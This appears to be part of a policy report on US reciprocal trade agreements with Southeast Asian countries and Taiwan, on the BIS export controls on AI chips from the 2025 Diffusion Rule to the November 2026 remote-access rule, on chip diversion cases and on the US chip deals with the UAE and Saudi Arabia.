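Yin (2025), in *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II*, written for the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, considers what would happen if the governments disagreed. Malaysia would have to persuade the United States that it did not share the concern. American officials could cite the negotiating record, or a defence memorandum the two countries signed a few days after the trade agreement. If that failed, they could threaten to end the agreement. Yin concludes that Washington would largely decide the outcome because there is no dispute procedure.

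Yin's argument is about power more than wording, and it would apply to almost any agreement without an arbitrator. It is still the better guide to what would happen in a serious dispute. The ministry's strongest reply is that Malaysia would be even more exposed to unilateral tariffs without an agreement, and that it now at least has a channel for consultation.

The sentence on export controls in article 5.2 does not contain the word "shared", so neither side's argument about "shared" concerns settles the question for AI chips. On that sentence, the ministry argues instead that Malaysia will act only through its own law, and it cites the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which already controls sensitive exports. Responding to a similar argument about another clause, Yin persuasively argues that when a government promises that it "shall" do something in accordance with its laws, the lack of a suitable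 law is a reason to pass one, not an exemption.

Yin also warns that if Malaysia acts against Chinese or European companies at American request, their governments could retaliate or challenge it at the WTO. In 2025 Malaysia joined a group of WTO members that arbitrate appeals among themselves, so it could face a binding ruling. Investors could also sue under one of Malaysia's more than 70 investment agreements, the type of treaty whose spread Guzman explained. Such suits could make it expensive for Malaysia to keep its promises to the United States.

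### The same clauses in other agreements

Cambodia signed its agreement on the same day as Malaysia, and Indonesia's dates from February 2026. The World Trade Institute, a research centre in Bern, publishes the Cambodian and Indonesian texts as *Cambodia* and *Indonesia* (2026). Taiwan signed on 12 February. Because the United States does not formally recognise Taiwan, two representative offices concluded the US–Taiwan *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

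| | Malaysia | Cambodia | Indonesia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching US import restrictions | For a "shared" concern | In a way that does not infringe "sovereign interests" | For a shared concern "identified by the Parties" | Against territories that both sides agree on |
| US export controls | Align with all unilateral controls in force | Align with relevant controls case by case, at US request | Align with US controls | Align with controls in force and add rules against chip diversion |
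| Source code for a specific investigation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Government purchases exempt from the technology clause | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Notice to leave | 180 days | Six months | 30 days | Six months |

The agreements share so much wording that American negotiators evidently worked from a template. Yin suspected this in November 2025, when only the Malaysian and Cambodian texts were public in full.

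Some of the remaining differences have a plausible justification. Cambodia is officially a least developed country with a small administration, as the preamble to its agreement acknowledges, so case-by-case requests would be easier for it to handle than the whole of American export law. MITI gives the same explanation for Cambodia's better treatment. But no published criterion explains why Indonesia got a clearer "shared concern" clause than Malaysia, or why either side can leave the Indonesian agreement in a month.

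The texts are public, so anyone can make this comparison. Outsiders cannot do the same with the Dutch and Japanese understanding on chipmaking machines, because its terms remain secret.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it accepted the most detailed security requirements. It must:

- issue further rules to prevent the diversion of advanced chips and computing equipment to a group of countries that US law defines as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
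- align its rules with BIS's foreign direct product rule on chips;
- set up administrative and criminal enforcement;
- extend its controls to technology that people can send electronically;
- keep technology from "countries of concern" out of its cloud systems and internet data centres.

The Taiwanese agreement bars Taiwan from science and technology partnerships with authorities of countries of concern, especially in AI and other critical fields. This security requirement would seem to rule out joint safety research with a Chinese government institute, even on AI accidents that both sides want to prevent.

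Taiwan must also accept FDA approval as sufficient evidence for American-made medical devices within six months of the agreement taking effect. Software that reads X-rays is often a medical device, so Taiwan would import American safety requirements for some uses of AI, along with any weakening of those requirements. Yin raises the same concern about Malaysian consumers, who would have to follow regulatory decisions in Washington that they cannot influence.

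Under a footnote in the Taiwanese agreement, a standard can count as international regardless of where the body that wrote it is based or whether governments run that body. This definition benefits private American standards organisations, which could matter if they write the first widely used tests for AI.

Argentina's terms are the loosest of the five. Ambassador Jamieson Greer signed for the United States on 5 February, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Signs the United States–Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment* (2026). Under the text published by the World Trade Institute as *Argentina* (2026), the country must match American trade measures "when appropriate" and help coordinate its export-control goals with American ones. Argentina is less suspected than Malaysia of being a route for smuggled chips, so the looser terms may reflect lower risk. They may also reflect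 its government's friendly relations with President Trump. The United States has published nothing that would let outsiders judge either explanation.

The law firm DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal* reports that analysts consider the agreement's text heavily one-sided, because clauses beginning "Indonesia shall" far outnumber those that bind the United States. Counting clauses is a crude measure, since a single American tariff cut may be worth more than many regulatory promises, but it gives a fair idea of whose rules the agreement is meant to spread.

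### The tariffs behind the agreements

In these agreements, the United States promised to lower the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump had announced in April 2025. He had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which no earlier president had used for tariffs. Courts had already questioned this use of the law when Malaysia signed. Yin warned that the agreements could become void if the Supreme Court ruled against the president.

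On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed its agreement with the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law does not authorise tariffs. The ruling concerned American law and did not cancel any agreement, but it removed much of the reason for having one. Indonesia had just accepted a 19 percent tariff, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia, US sign reciprocal tariff agreement* (2026).

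Malaysia's experience is easiest to follow in Yusof (2026), *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*:

| Period | US tariff on Malaysian goods | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 24 percent announced | Emergency powers |
| August 2025 | 19 percent | Emergency powers, after trade talks |
| February 2026 | 10 percent | Temporary levy on all countries |
| July 2026 | 10 percent | Investigation of forced labour |

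For several months, countries that had signed no agreement faced the same temporary 10 percent tariff as Malaysia, which had negotiated a rate of 19 percent. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, Malaysia's alternative to a deal had suddenly improved, so it had less reason to accept burdensome conditions. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) reported in June that trade between Malaysia and the United States had grown in the first four months of the year, even though Malaysia had not ratified the agreement. In July the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that the government would assess the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

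The United States then rebuilt its bargaining power under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices after an investigation. The first of the new tariffs, on 24 July, concerned forced labour. Malaysia was one of 17 economies in the 10 percent tier, as The Star's *Malaysia among 17 economies subject to lower 10% US Section 301 tariff* (2026) reported. Cambodia and Indonesia were also in that tier, while Thailand, Vietnam, Singapore and the Philippines faced 12.5 percent. Yusof writes that Malaysia's place depends on carrying out the labour reforms it had promised. Malaysia's signature therefore brought it a small benefit even without ratification, a tariff 2.5 percentage points lower than its neighbours in the higher tier faced.

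American officials made a larger threat in November, when they announced tariffs in response to excess industrial capacity abroad. The range for Malaysia was 18 to 25 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Johari said that talks would continue into the first quarter of 2027 and that Malaysia wanted its total tariff to stay at or below the agreed 19 percent. Article 7.4 weakens his legal position because it allows either country to impose additional tariffs against unfair trade practices. Malaysia had accepted obligations on export controls, source code and product testing without getting a firm limit on the tariff.

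The ruling also weakened a penalty in the agreements. If Malaysia or Indonesia signs a trade deal that the United States considers a threat to its essential interests, the United States may withdraw and restore the tariff in its April 2025 executive order. That order can no longer support a tariff, so American officials would have to use another law, such as section 301, and would need an investigation to justify the new rate.

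By late November the partners' positions differed widely. The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026) reported that Cambodia faced a tariff of up to 18 percent, which could rise if negotiations went badly. Indonesia expected to face the rate set in its agreement. Taiwan had a 15 percent tariff with special treatment for semiconductors, but its legislature had to approve the agreement. Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) had called that approval the greatest challenge to putting the agreement into force.

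The tariff rate on a country's exports does not reliably show whether the security clauses in its trade agreement apply. The agreements take effect only after each side notifies the other that it has completed its legal procedures, but the United States can change a tariff at any time. A country's exports may therefore face the agreed rate before the country has any duty to align its export controls.

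On 17 November, President Trump and Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, confirmed in Manila the main terms of another US trade agreement, according to a joint statement from the White House (2026). The News International expected the agreement to take months to come into effect. Thailand faced a 12.5 percent tariff and hoped to keep its new rate below 18 percent.

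## American rules for AI chips worldwide, 2025 to 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia promised in their trade agreements to align with American export controls, but those controls can change after a partner signs. In January 2025 the controls on AI chips were a worldwide system of quotas, which BIS never enforced. By November 2026 they had become a narrower rule aimed at five countries and at foreign data centres with Chinese customers.

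### Three groups of countries

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. American companies already needed a licence to send advanced chips to China, Russia and several dozen other countries. The new rule extended that requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it to different degrees for three groups of countries, which commentators called tiers.

The top group consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and much of western Europe. Buyers there faced few limits. The bottom group, which could not get the chips, consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore, were in the middle.

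BIS capped each middle-group country's chip imports by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the cap was 790 million TPP per country, which works out at about 49,900 H100s. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reports that orders of up to 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

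A middle-group government could double its country's cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the US government certain assurances. The White House (2025) presented these agreements as a way to build an "international ecosystem of shared values". The uniform rule therefore included a bilateral option. Every middle-group government started from the same cap and could get the same increase, but American officials would have had to agree on the assurances with each country separately.

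### Approved operators and model weights

A company could also seek approval for itself by meeting BIS's security standard, without waiting for its government to sign an agreement. One with headquarters in a middle-group country, such as the Emirati company G42, could become a "National Verified End User" and buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years. These chips would not count towards the national cap, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. One approved company could therefore import more than three times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in its country combined, even if its government had negotiated the doubled cap.

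American companies and others from the top group could apply for a universal approval, which let them build in many countries without separate licences. Approved companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in top-group countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with 400,000 chips could have placed up to 28,000 in Malaysia and up to 100,000 in all middle-group countries combined.

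Approved operators of both kinds had to meet FedRAMP High or an equivalent standard. FedRAMP High is the US government's security baseline for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Operators also had to control who entered the building, vet their staff, report regularly to BIS and let American officials review their sites. BIS (2025) gave them a year, instead of the usual 120 days, to comply with three of the requirements.

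Nearly all of these were security requirements. The main exception, according to the Carnegie Endowment, was an assurance that the operator would not use the chips to violate human rights, for instance through mass surveillance. The rule did not require approved operators to test models for dangerous abilities or to report accidents that a model had caused.

The Diffusion Rule also contained the first American export control specifically for model weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export these weights to the bottom group. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top group could store them, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, personnel and supply chains. BIS also claimed authority over weights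 that foreign companies produced abroad with controlled chips, much as the United States has consent rights over plutonium from American-supplied reactors.

BIS exempted open-weight models and meant to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one. This was realistic, since controlling a model would achieve nothing if people could download a better one for free. But it also meant that the control would cover fewer models as open ones improved. If the best open model is about three months behind the best closed one, as Raschka calculated in December 2026, the control would now apply to little more than the latest releases.

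### The arguments over the quotas

Supporters of the Diffusion Rule could point out that every buyer could know in advance what it had to do. Operators in Kenya and Brazil could read the same document, meet the same standard and expect the same number of chips. The caps also limited how many chips could be smuggled. If a country can import only 50,000 H100s outside the approved data centres, smugglers there cannot pass on more than that, however poor the inspections are. Under a licence without a quota, preventing smuggling depends on how well the buyer is checked.

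CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the problem the quotas were meant to solve. Cloud companies build data centres where power is cheap, permits are easy to get and tax breaks are generous, but those places are not always aligned with American priorities or well insulated from Chinese influence. Each new data centre also adds a place from which chips can be diverted.

The ranking offended many of the countries in the middle. SemiAnalysis (2025), a chip research firm, observed that Singapore was in the same group as Yemen, although the United States trusts Singapore enough to sell it F-35 fighter jets. The rule also split the European Union, putting Germany and the Netherlands in the top group but capping Poland and Portugal, even though goods move freely among all four. BIS could reply that a country's export enforcement matters more than its friendship with the United States, but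 it did not publish country scores that would have shown Poland what it lacked.

Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Oracle argued that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. Both American companies were defending their own sales. SemiAnalysis thought the universal approvals favoured Microsoft, Google and Amazon, because these large American cloud companies could meet the security and location requirements more easily than smaller rivals could. Uniform criteria can therefore favour companies that already meet them.

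The claim that buyers would turn to China was weak when critics first made it. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. A capped country therefore had few other places to buy in quantity. The claim is stronger now because Chinese chips are available abroad, and a quota on all middle-group countries gives a rival a market of more than a hundred governments with the same complaint.

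### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS dropped the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, telling its enforcement staff to ignore it and promising a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote at the time that officials could keep the groups of countries, tighten the limits on everyone, loosen them on everyone, or use chips as leverage in separate deals, which it called "bilateral horse-trading". The law firm Steptoe warned that separate deals could fragment the controls and make it easier to divert chips to China.

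The delay before formal repeal left lawyers unsure which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten or restated some of them. It was unclear, for example, whether the requirements covered sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. investingLive (2026), a financial news site, attributed this gap to the decision not to enforce the rule. But a BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said the guidance of May 2026 only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". BIS was probably right about the law, but its need to explain the requirements a year later suggests that exporters had not understood them.

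Officials also sent mixed signals about China. In January 2026 the administration reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, directly to Chinese buyers. That same month, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Congress was discussing how to stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Tom's Hardware reported that the Commerce Department was working on a new approach to chip exports but that the department denied it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule. By July 2026 the department had no plans for a worldwide replacement, though it had issued a separate rule for the UAE.

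BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced its new controls. The repeal also removed the control on model weights. The United States now controls the chips that companies need to train a leading model but has no export control written for the finished model, which is much easier to move.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The November rule is mainly meant to close a gap that BIS had left open for years. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. American export controls therefore did not stop data centres in Malaysia from renting chips to Chinese companies.

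Chinese companies took advantage of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. He argues that this system was mostly the US government's choice, and the two BIS opinions support him.

BIS may not have had the power to control remote use directly. American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology between places, and a remote login moves none of them in the usual sense. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the summer, according to Gear Live (2026). BIS did not wait for the act and attached the new requirement to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips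 needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a server maker cannot avoid the rule by declining to ask who the customers are. The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so a supplier also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

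If a data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". Lawsuits will be difficult, though, because the 2018 export control law exempts BIS from most ordinary court review of agency decisions. A later administration could therefore undo the rule more easily than a judge could.

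The November rule refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" chips. BIS explains in a footnote that it uses these words in place of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires them. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but an "SI semiconductor" in the rule is the same kind of product that BIS called an advanced computing chip in 2025. The change of name adds no new test of a model's abilities.

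### How much computing power is "significant"

The licence requirement begins when access exceeds 12 million units of TPP. Dividing that figure by the TPP of one chip gives the number that a data centre can supply to these customers without a licence:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200, in a 72-chip rack | 40,000 | 300, or about four racks |

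This is a small part of a modern data centre, but it is enough to train a large model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The run would have taken about five months on 758 H800s. Training a leading model in 2026 takes far more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold probably does what BIS intended.

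The limit applies to one data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Batam, Indonesia. If the sites are linked, the total is 800 × 15,824, or 12.7 million units, and the operator needs a licence. If they are separate, each supplies 6.3 million and neither needs a licence under this part of the rule.

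A Chinese company could thus rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below the limit everywhere. It could not easily train one large model on chips scattered this way, because they would have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections, but it could run a finished model on them, since each user's request can go to a different site. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training at home and running their models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

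The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS decided that they do not pose the same national security threat, so companies such as ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, do not need a licence for much of their ordinary business. The exemption is also the hardest part of the rule to check, because the same chips can both rank videos and train language models, and an outsider cannot tell which they are doing from the purchase order, the building or the customer's name.

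BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. Chips already on their way have a shorter grace period, which ends on 21 December.

### Licences for five countries

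The other main change restores the older licence requirement for China, Russia, the Gulf states and several dozen other countries, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A chip sale to any of these five added countries now needs a licence even if no Chinese company is involved. The requirement does not cover Poland and Switzerland, which had caps under the Diffusion Rule.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | November 2026 rule |
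|---|---|---|
| Countries that need a licence | All, with wide exceptions for the top group | Several dozen, plus the five |
| Limit on quantity | About 50,000 H100s for each middle-group country | No national cap |
| Way to better terms | Government assurances or company approval | Individual licences, or an American parent company |
| Remote use | Approved operators screen their customers | Licence above 12 million TPP |
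| Model weights | Control on the strongest closed models | None |
| Enforcement | Never | From 19 November 2026 |

Companies with an American parent are exempt from the five-country requirement. If Microsoft orders chips for a data centre in Johor, the supplier needs no licence but has to file reports, monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian company building a data centre next door needs a licence for the same chips.

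American ownership is a reasonable sign of lower risk, since prosecutors can reach the parent company. But a Japanese or German operator in Singapore does not get the exemption, although its government is a close American ally. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies from all 18 partner countries could apply for universal approval. The new ownership criterion is simple to apply, and it helps American cloud companies against every competitor in the region.

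The exemption does not cover the data-centre requirement, so an American company that rented more than 758 H100s in Johor to Chinese customers would still need a licence. However, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

BIS said it chose the five countries for their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" but gave no evidence for individual countries, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes. Court cases and trade statistics make the choice of the Southeast Asian countries plausible. But BIS has published no measure of risk, so there is no way to tell whether Brazil scored worse than Vietnam or India, or what Singapore would have to change to be removed from the list.

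The threats against governments have the same weakness. Countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export system, and BIS may add foreign companies to its Entity List, which names buyers who need a licence for American goods that others can buy freely. BIS has not explained how many smuggled chips, or how few prosecutions, would count as tolerance, so American officials can decide each case during negotiations.

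A smaller part of the rule concerns chip factories, which already have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless the customer can show otherwise. BIS has given chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A designer in Singapore that does not work on AI may therefore have to prove more to its manufacturer than it did in October.

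### Known diversion cases

Prosecutors have found several smuggling routes through the countries on the list. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that were shipped there and then sent on to Malaysia. Police suspected them of misleading the suppliers about the final users. In November 2025, American prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. A month later, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that involved at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. Workers had replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company.

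In a larger case made public in March 2026, American prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over sales of about $2.5 billion to a Southeast Asian company. They allege that the company sent many of the servers on to China, and that the group set out thousands of dummy servers to make the warehouse look full to anyone who came to check. If that is true, inspectors who only count servers can easily miss this kind of diversion.

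Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is the most prominent case still under investigation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) summarises press reports that put the company's deals for Nvidia chips at $12 billion. American officials suspect that some of the chips went to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, days before BIS released the rule, and returned to the post by early December. The rule does not name Megaspeed, but *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

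Court cases show that chips are diverted, but not how many. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nanos and colleagues put the total so far at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be about a million H100s, or 20 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for one country.

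Nanos and colleagues' public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where a server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in server exports to China. Some of this is ordinary servers, which need no licence, so they also looked at prices. Servers moving through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which points to AI servers.

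This is good evidence of a large indirect trade but weaker evidence of its exact size. An average price depends on how customs officers count units, and some of the trade in 2026 could be H200s that BIS had licensed for China. SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data behind its estimate. Even the lower figure from 2025 would be serious, since 140,000 chips are many times the number that DeepSeek reported using for V3.

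### What BIS can check

BIS has a small staff for this work. Its 2025 budget of about $191 million also covered controls on many other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. More officers would help, but even several in each of the five countries could visit a data centre only occasionally.

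An officer on a visit can check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. The dummy-server allegation suggests that counting servers is not enough, so the officer also needs serial numbers and a way to see that the machines are running. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate a chip's location, which could do part of this checking continuously. Neither method shows who is using the chips.

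To enforce the limit on remote access, BIS would need to know which customers had logged in, who ultimately owned them, how many chips each had used, and whether a system described as a recommender was actually used as one. Only the operator has most of this information. BIS requires data centres and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership, but a Chinese buyer can hide behind a local company with a local director. The rule depends largely on companies checking themselves. It meets the verifiability test better for where chips go than for how customers use them.

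The reports about American-owned buyers give BIS a record of the chips delivered to Microsoft in Johor, which an officer can later compare with the machines on site. But the reports cover the buyers that worry BIS least. For the Malaysian company next door, BIS receives a licence application, which it can refuse or approve with conditions before the chips arrive.

BIS also may not have been able to plan enforcement as carefully as usual. It said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, so the officials who must now decide what counts as a linked data centre are interpreting text they didn't write. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS issued the rule without a prior comment period and will take comments until 19 January 2027, so some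 definitions may change.

### How companies and governments reacted

Companies reacted much faster than inspectors could have. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips had refused to supply smaller cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule permits such rentals below 12 million units, and at any size for recommender systems. But a seller that has to prove what it knew about a customer's customers may find it cheaper to refuse every cloud company that rents to Chinese firms.

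Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro had told customers there they could not ship existing orders. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused related loans. By early December, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. This evidence comes from the first weeks, when companies were waiting for licences and legal advice, so some of the business may return.

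John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the newest chips, but the United States does allow sales of H200s to China.

The Southeast Asian governments mostly avoided confrontation. Malaysia told its data centres to comply. Since July 2025 it had required companies to give notice and get a permit before sending American AI chips out of the country, but it still ended up on the list. Thailand went ahead with its trade agreement the day after BIS released the rule. These governments might reasonably ask what they would gain by adopting American controls if cooperative countries face the same licence requirement as careless ones.

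Singapore has responded by seeking "trusted access" for its legitimate businesses. BIS can grant such access through individual licences, but a standing exemption for named Singaporean companies would be closer to what the UAE received in July.

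## The chip deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The UAE needed more than two years to get the kind of exemption that would suit Singapore. The process began with a contract between two companies, followed by a framework between governments and then export licences. Saudi Arabia went through some of the same steps. American companies announced AI deals in both countries during President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, and that November the Commerce Department approved the same number of chips for one company in each country. In July 2026, only the UAE got the exemption.

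### Microsoft's agreement with G42

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE's ties to China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden. G42 removed equipment made by China's Huawei and moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

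The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft (2024) described as binding and the first of its kind. Despite the name, the agreement is between the two companies, and the governments only advised on the text. Microsoft also consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress and revised the draft in response. The agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed American standards on security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer screening (Microsoft, 2025).

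A private contract can allow closer checks than a government could easily get. TNW reports that the agreement gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, and a company that shares data centres with G42 can see more than an official who visits occasionally. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells through it, so it has a reason to overlook problems, much like the privacy certifiers whose clients pay them. Since neither government signed the agreement, American officials would have to respond to a breach through export licensing.

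Responsible AI is the closest thing to a safety requirement in the Gulf deals. Microsoft mentions it in its account but doesn't explain what G42 has to do. The two companies and an Abu Dhabi university have also set up a foundation to research responsible AI and promote standards for it, but the foundation has no power over anyone's products.

Microsoft's chip purchases moved faster than G42's. The Biden administration gave Microsoft licences for the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in its UAE data centres, and in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft credits the first licences largely to its work on the security conditions attached to them.

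### From the May 2025 framework to the first chips

The United States and the UAE announced their AI framework on 15 May 2025. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that would meet "robust US security standards". The White House added that the UAE would fund American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and would align its national security regulations further with American ones (Reuters, in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*).

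The two governments planned to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the framework, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US-UAE AI Partnership Will Ensure Protection of Critical Tech, Commerce Says* (2025). The group held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, more than ten months after the announcement.

The chips were also slow to arrive. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that negotiators were discussing 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies building in the UAE. In October 2025 the United States approved exports to the American companies but not to G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

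On 19 November, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most advanced chips. The table combines those licences with figures from *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an American journal of national security law.

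| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|
| Sought | 100,000 chips a year | 600,000 over three years |
| Licensed, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Received by early July 2026 | A "first batch" of unstated size | At least some, from December 2025 |
| From 10 July 2026 | No licence needed, until 6 April 2027 | Licence still needed |

Each licence covered about a third of what G42 wanted for one year and about a sixth of what Humain wanted. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips. On that estimate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the Abu Dhabi cluster's planned capacity.

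G42 waited longer than Humain, although the UAE had a longer record of negotiating with American officials. Just Security cites reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE on its investment pledges before approving sales. It also describes doubts in the State Department and Congress about the UAE's relations with China. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that the first batch of chips had arrived.

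### Public and secret conditions

The Commerce Department made both November licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its statement did not list them. It said BIS was "engaging with the companies" about the requirements, so they may not have been final when the department announced the approvals. In January 2026 Soliman urged the department to publish them, so that data-centre operators would know what to build and all trusted partners would follow the same protocols. Unless the department publishes them, outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and Humain, which were approved for the same number of chips on the same day, accepted the same audits.

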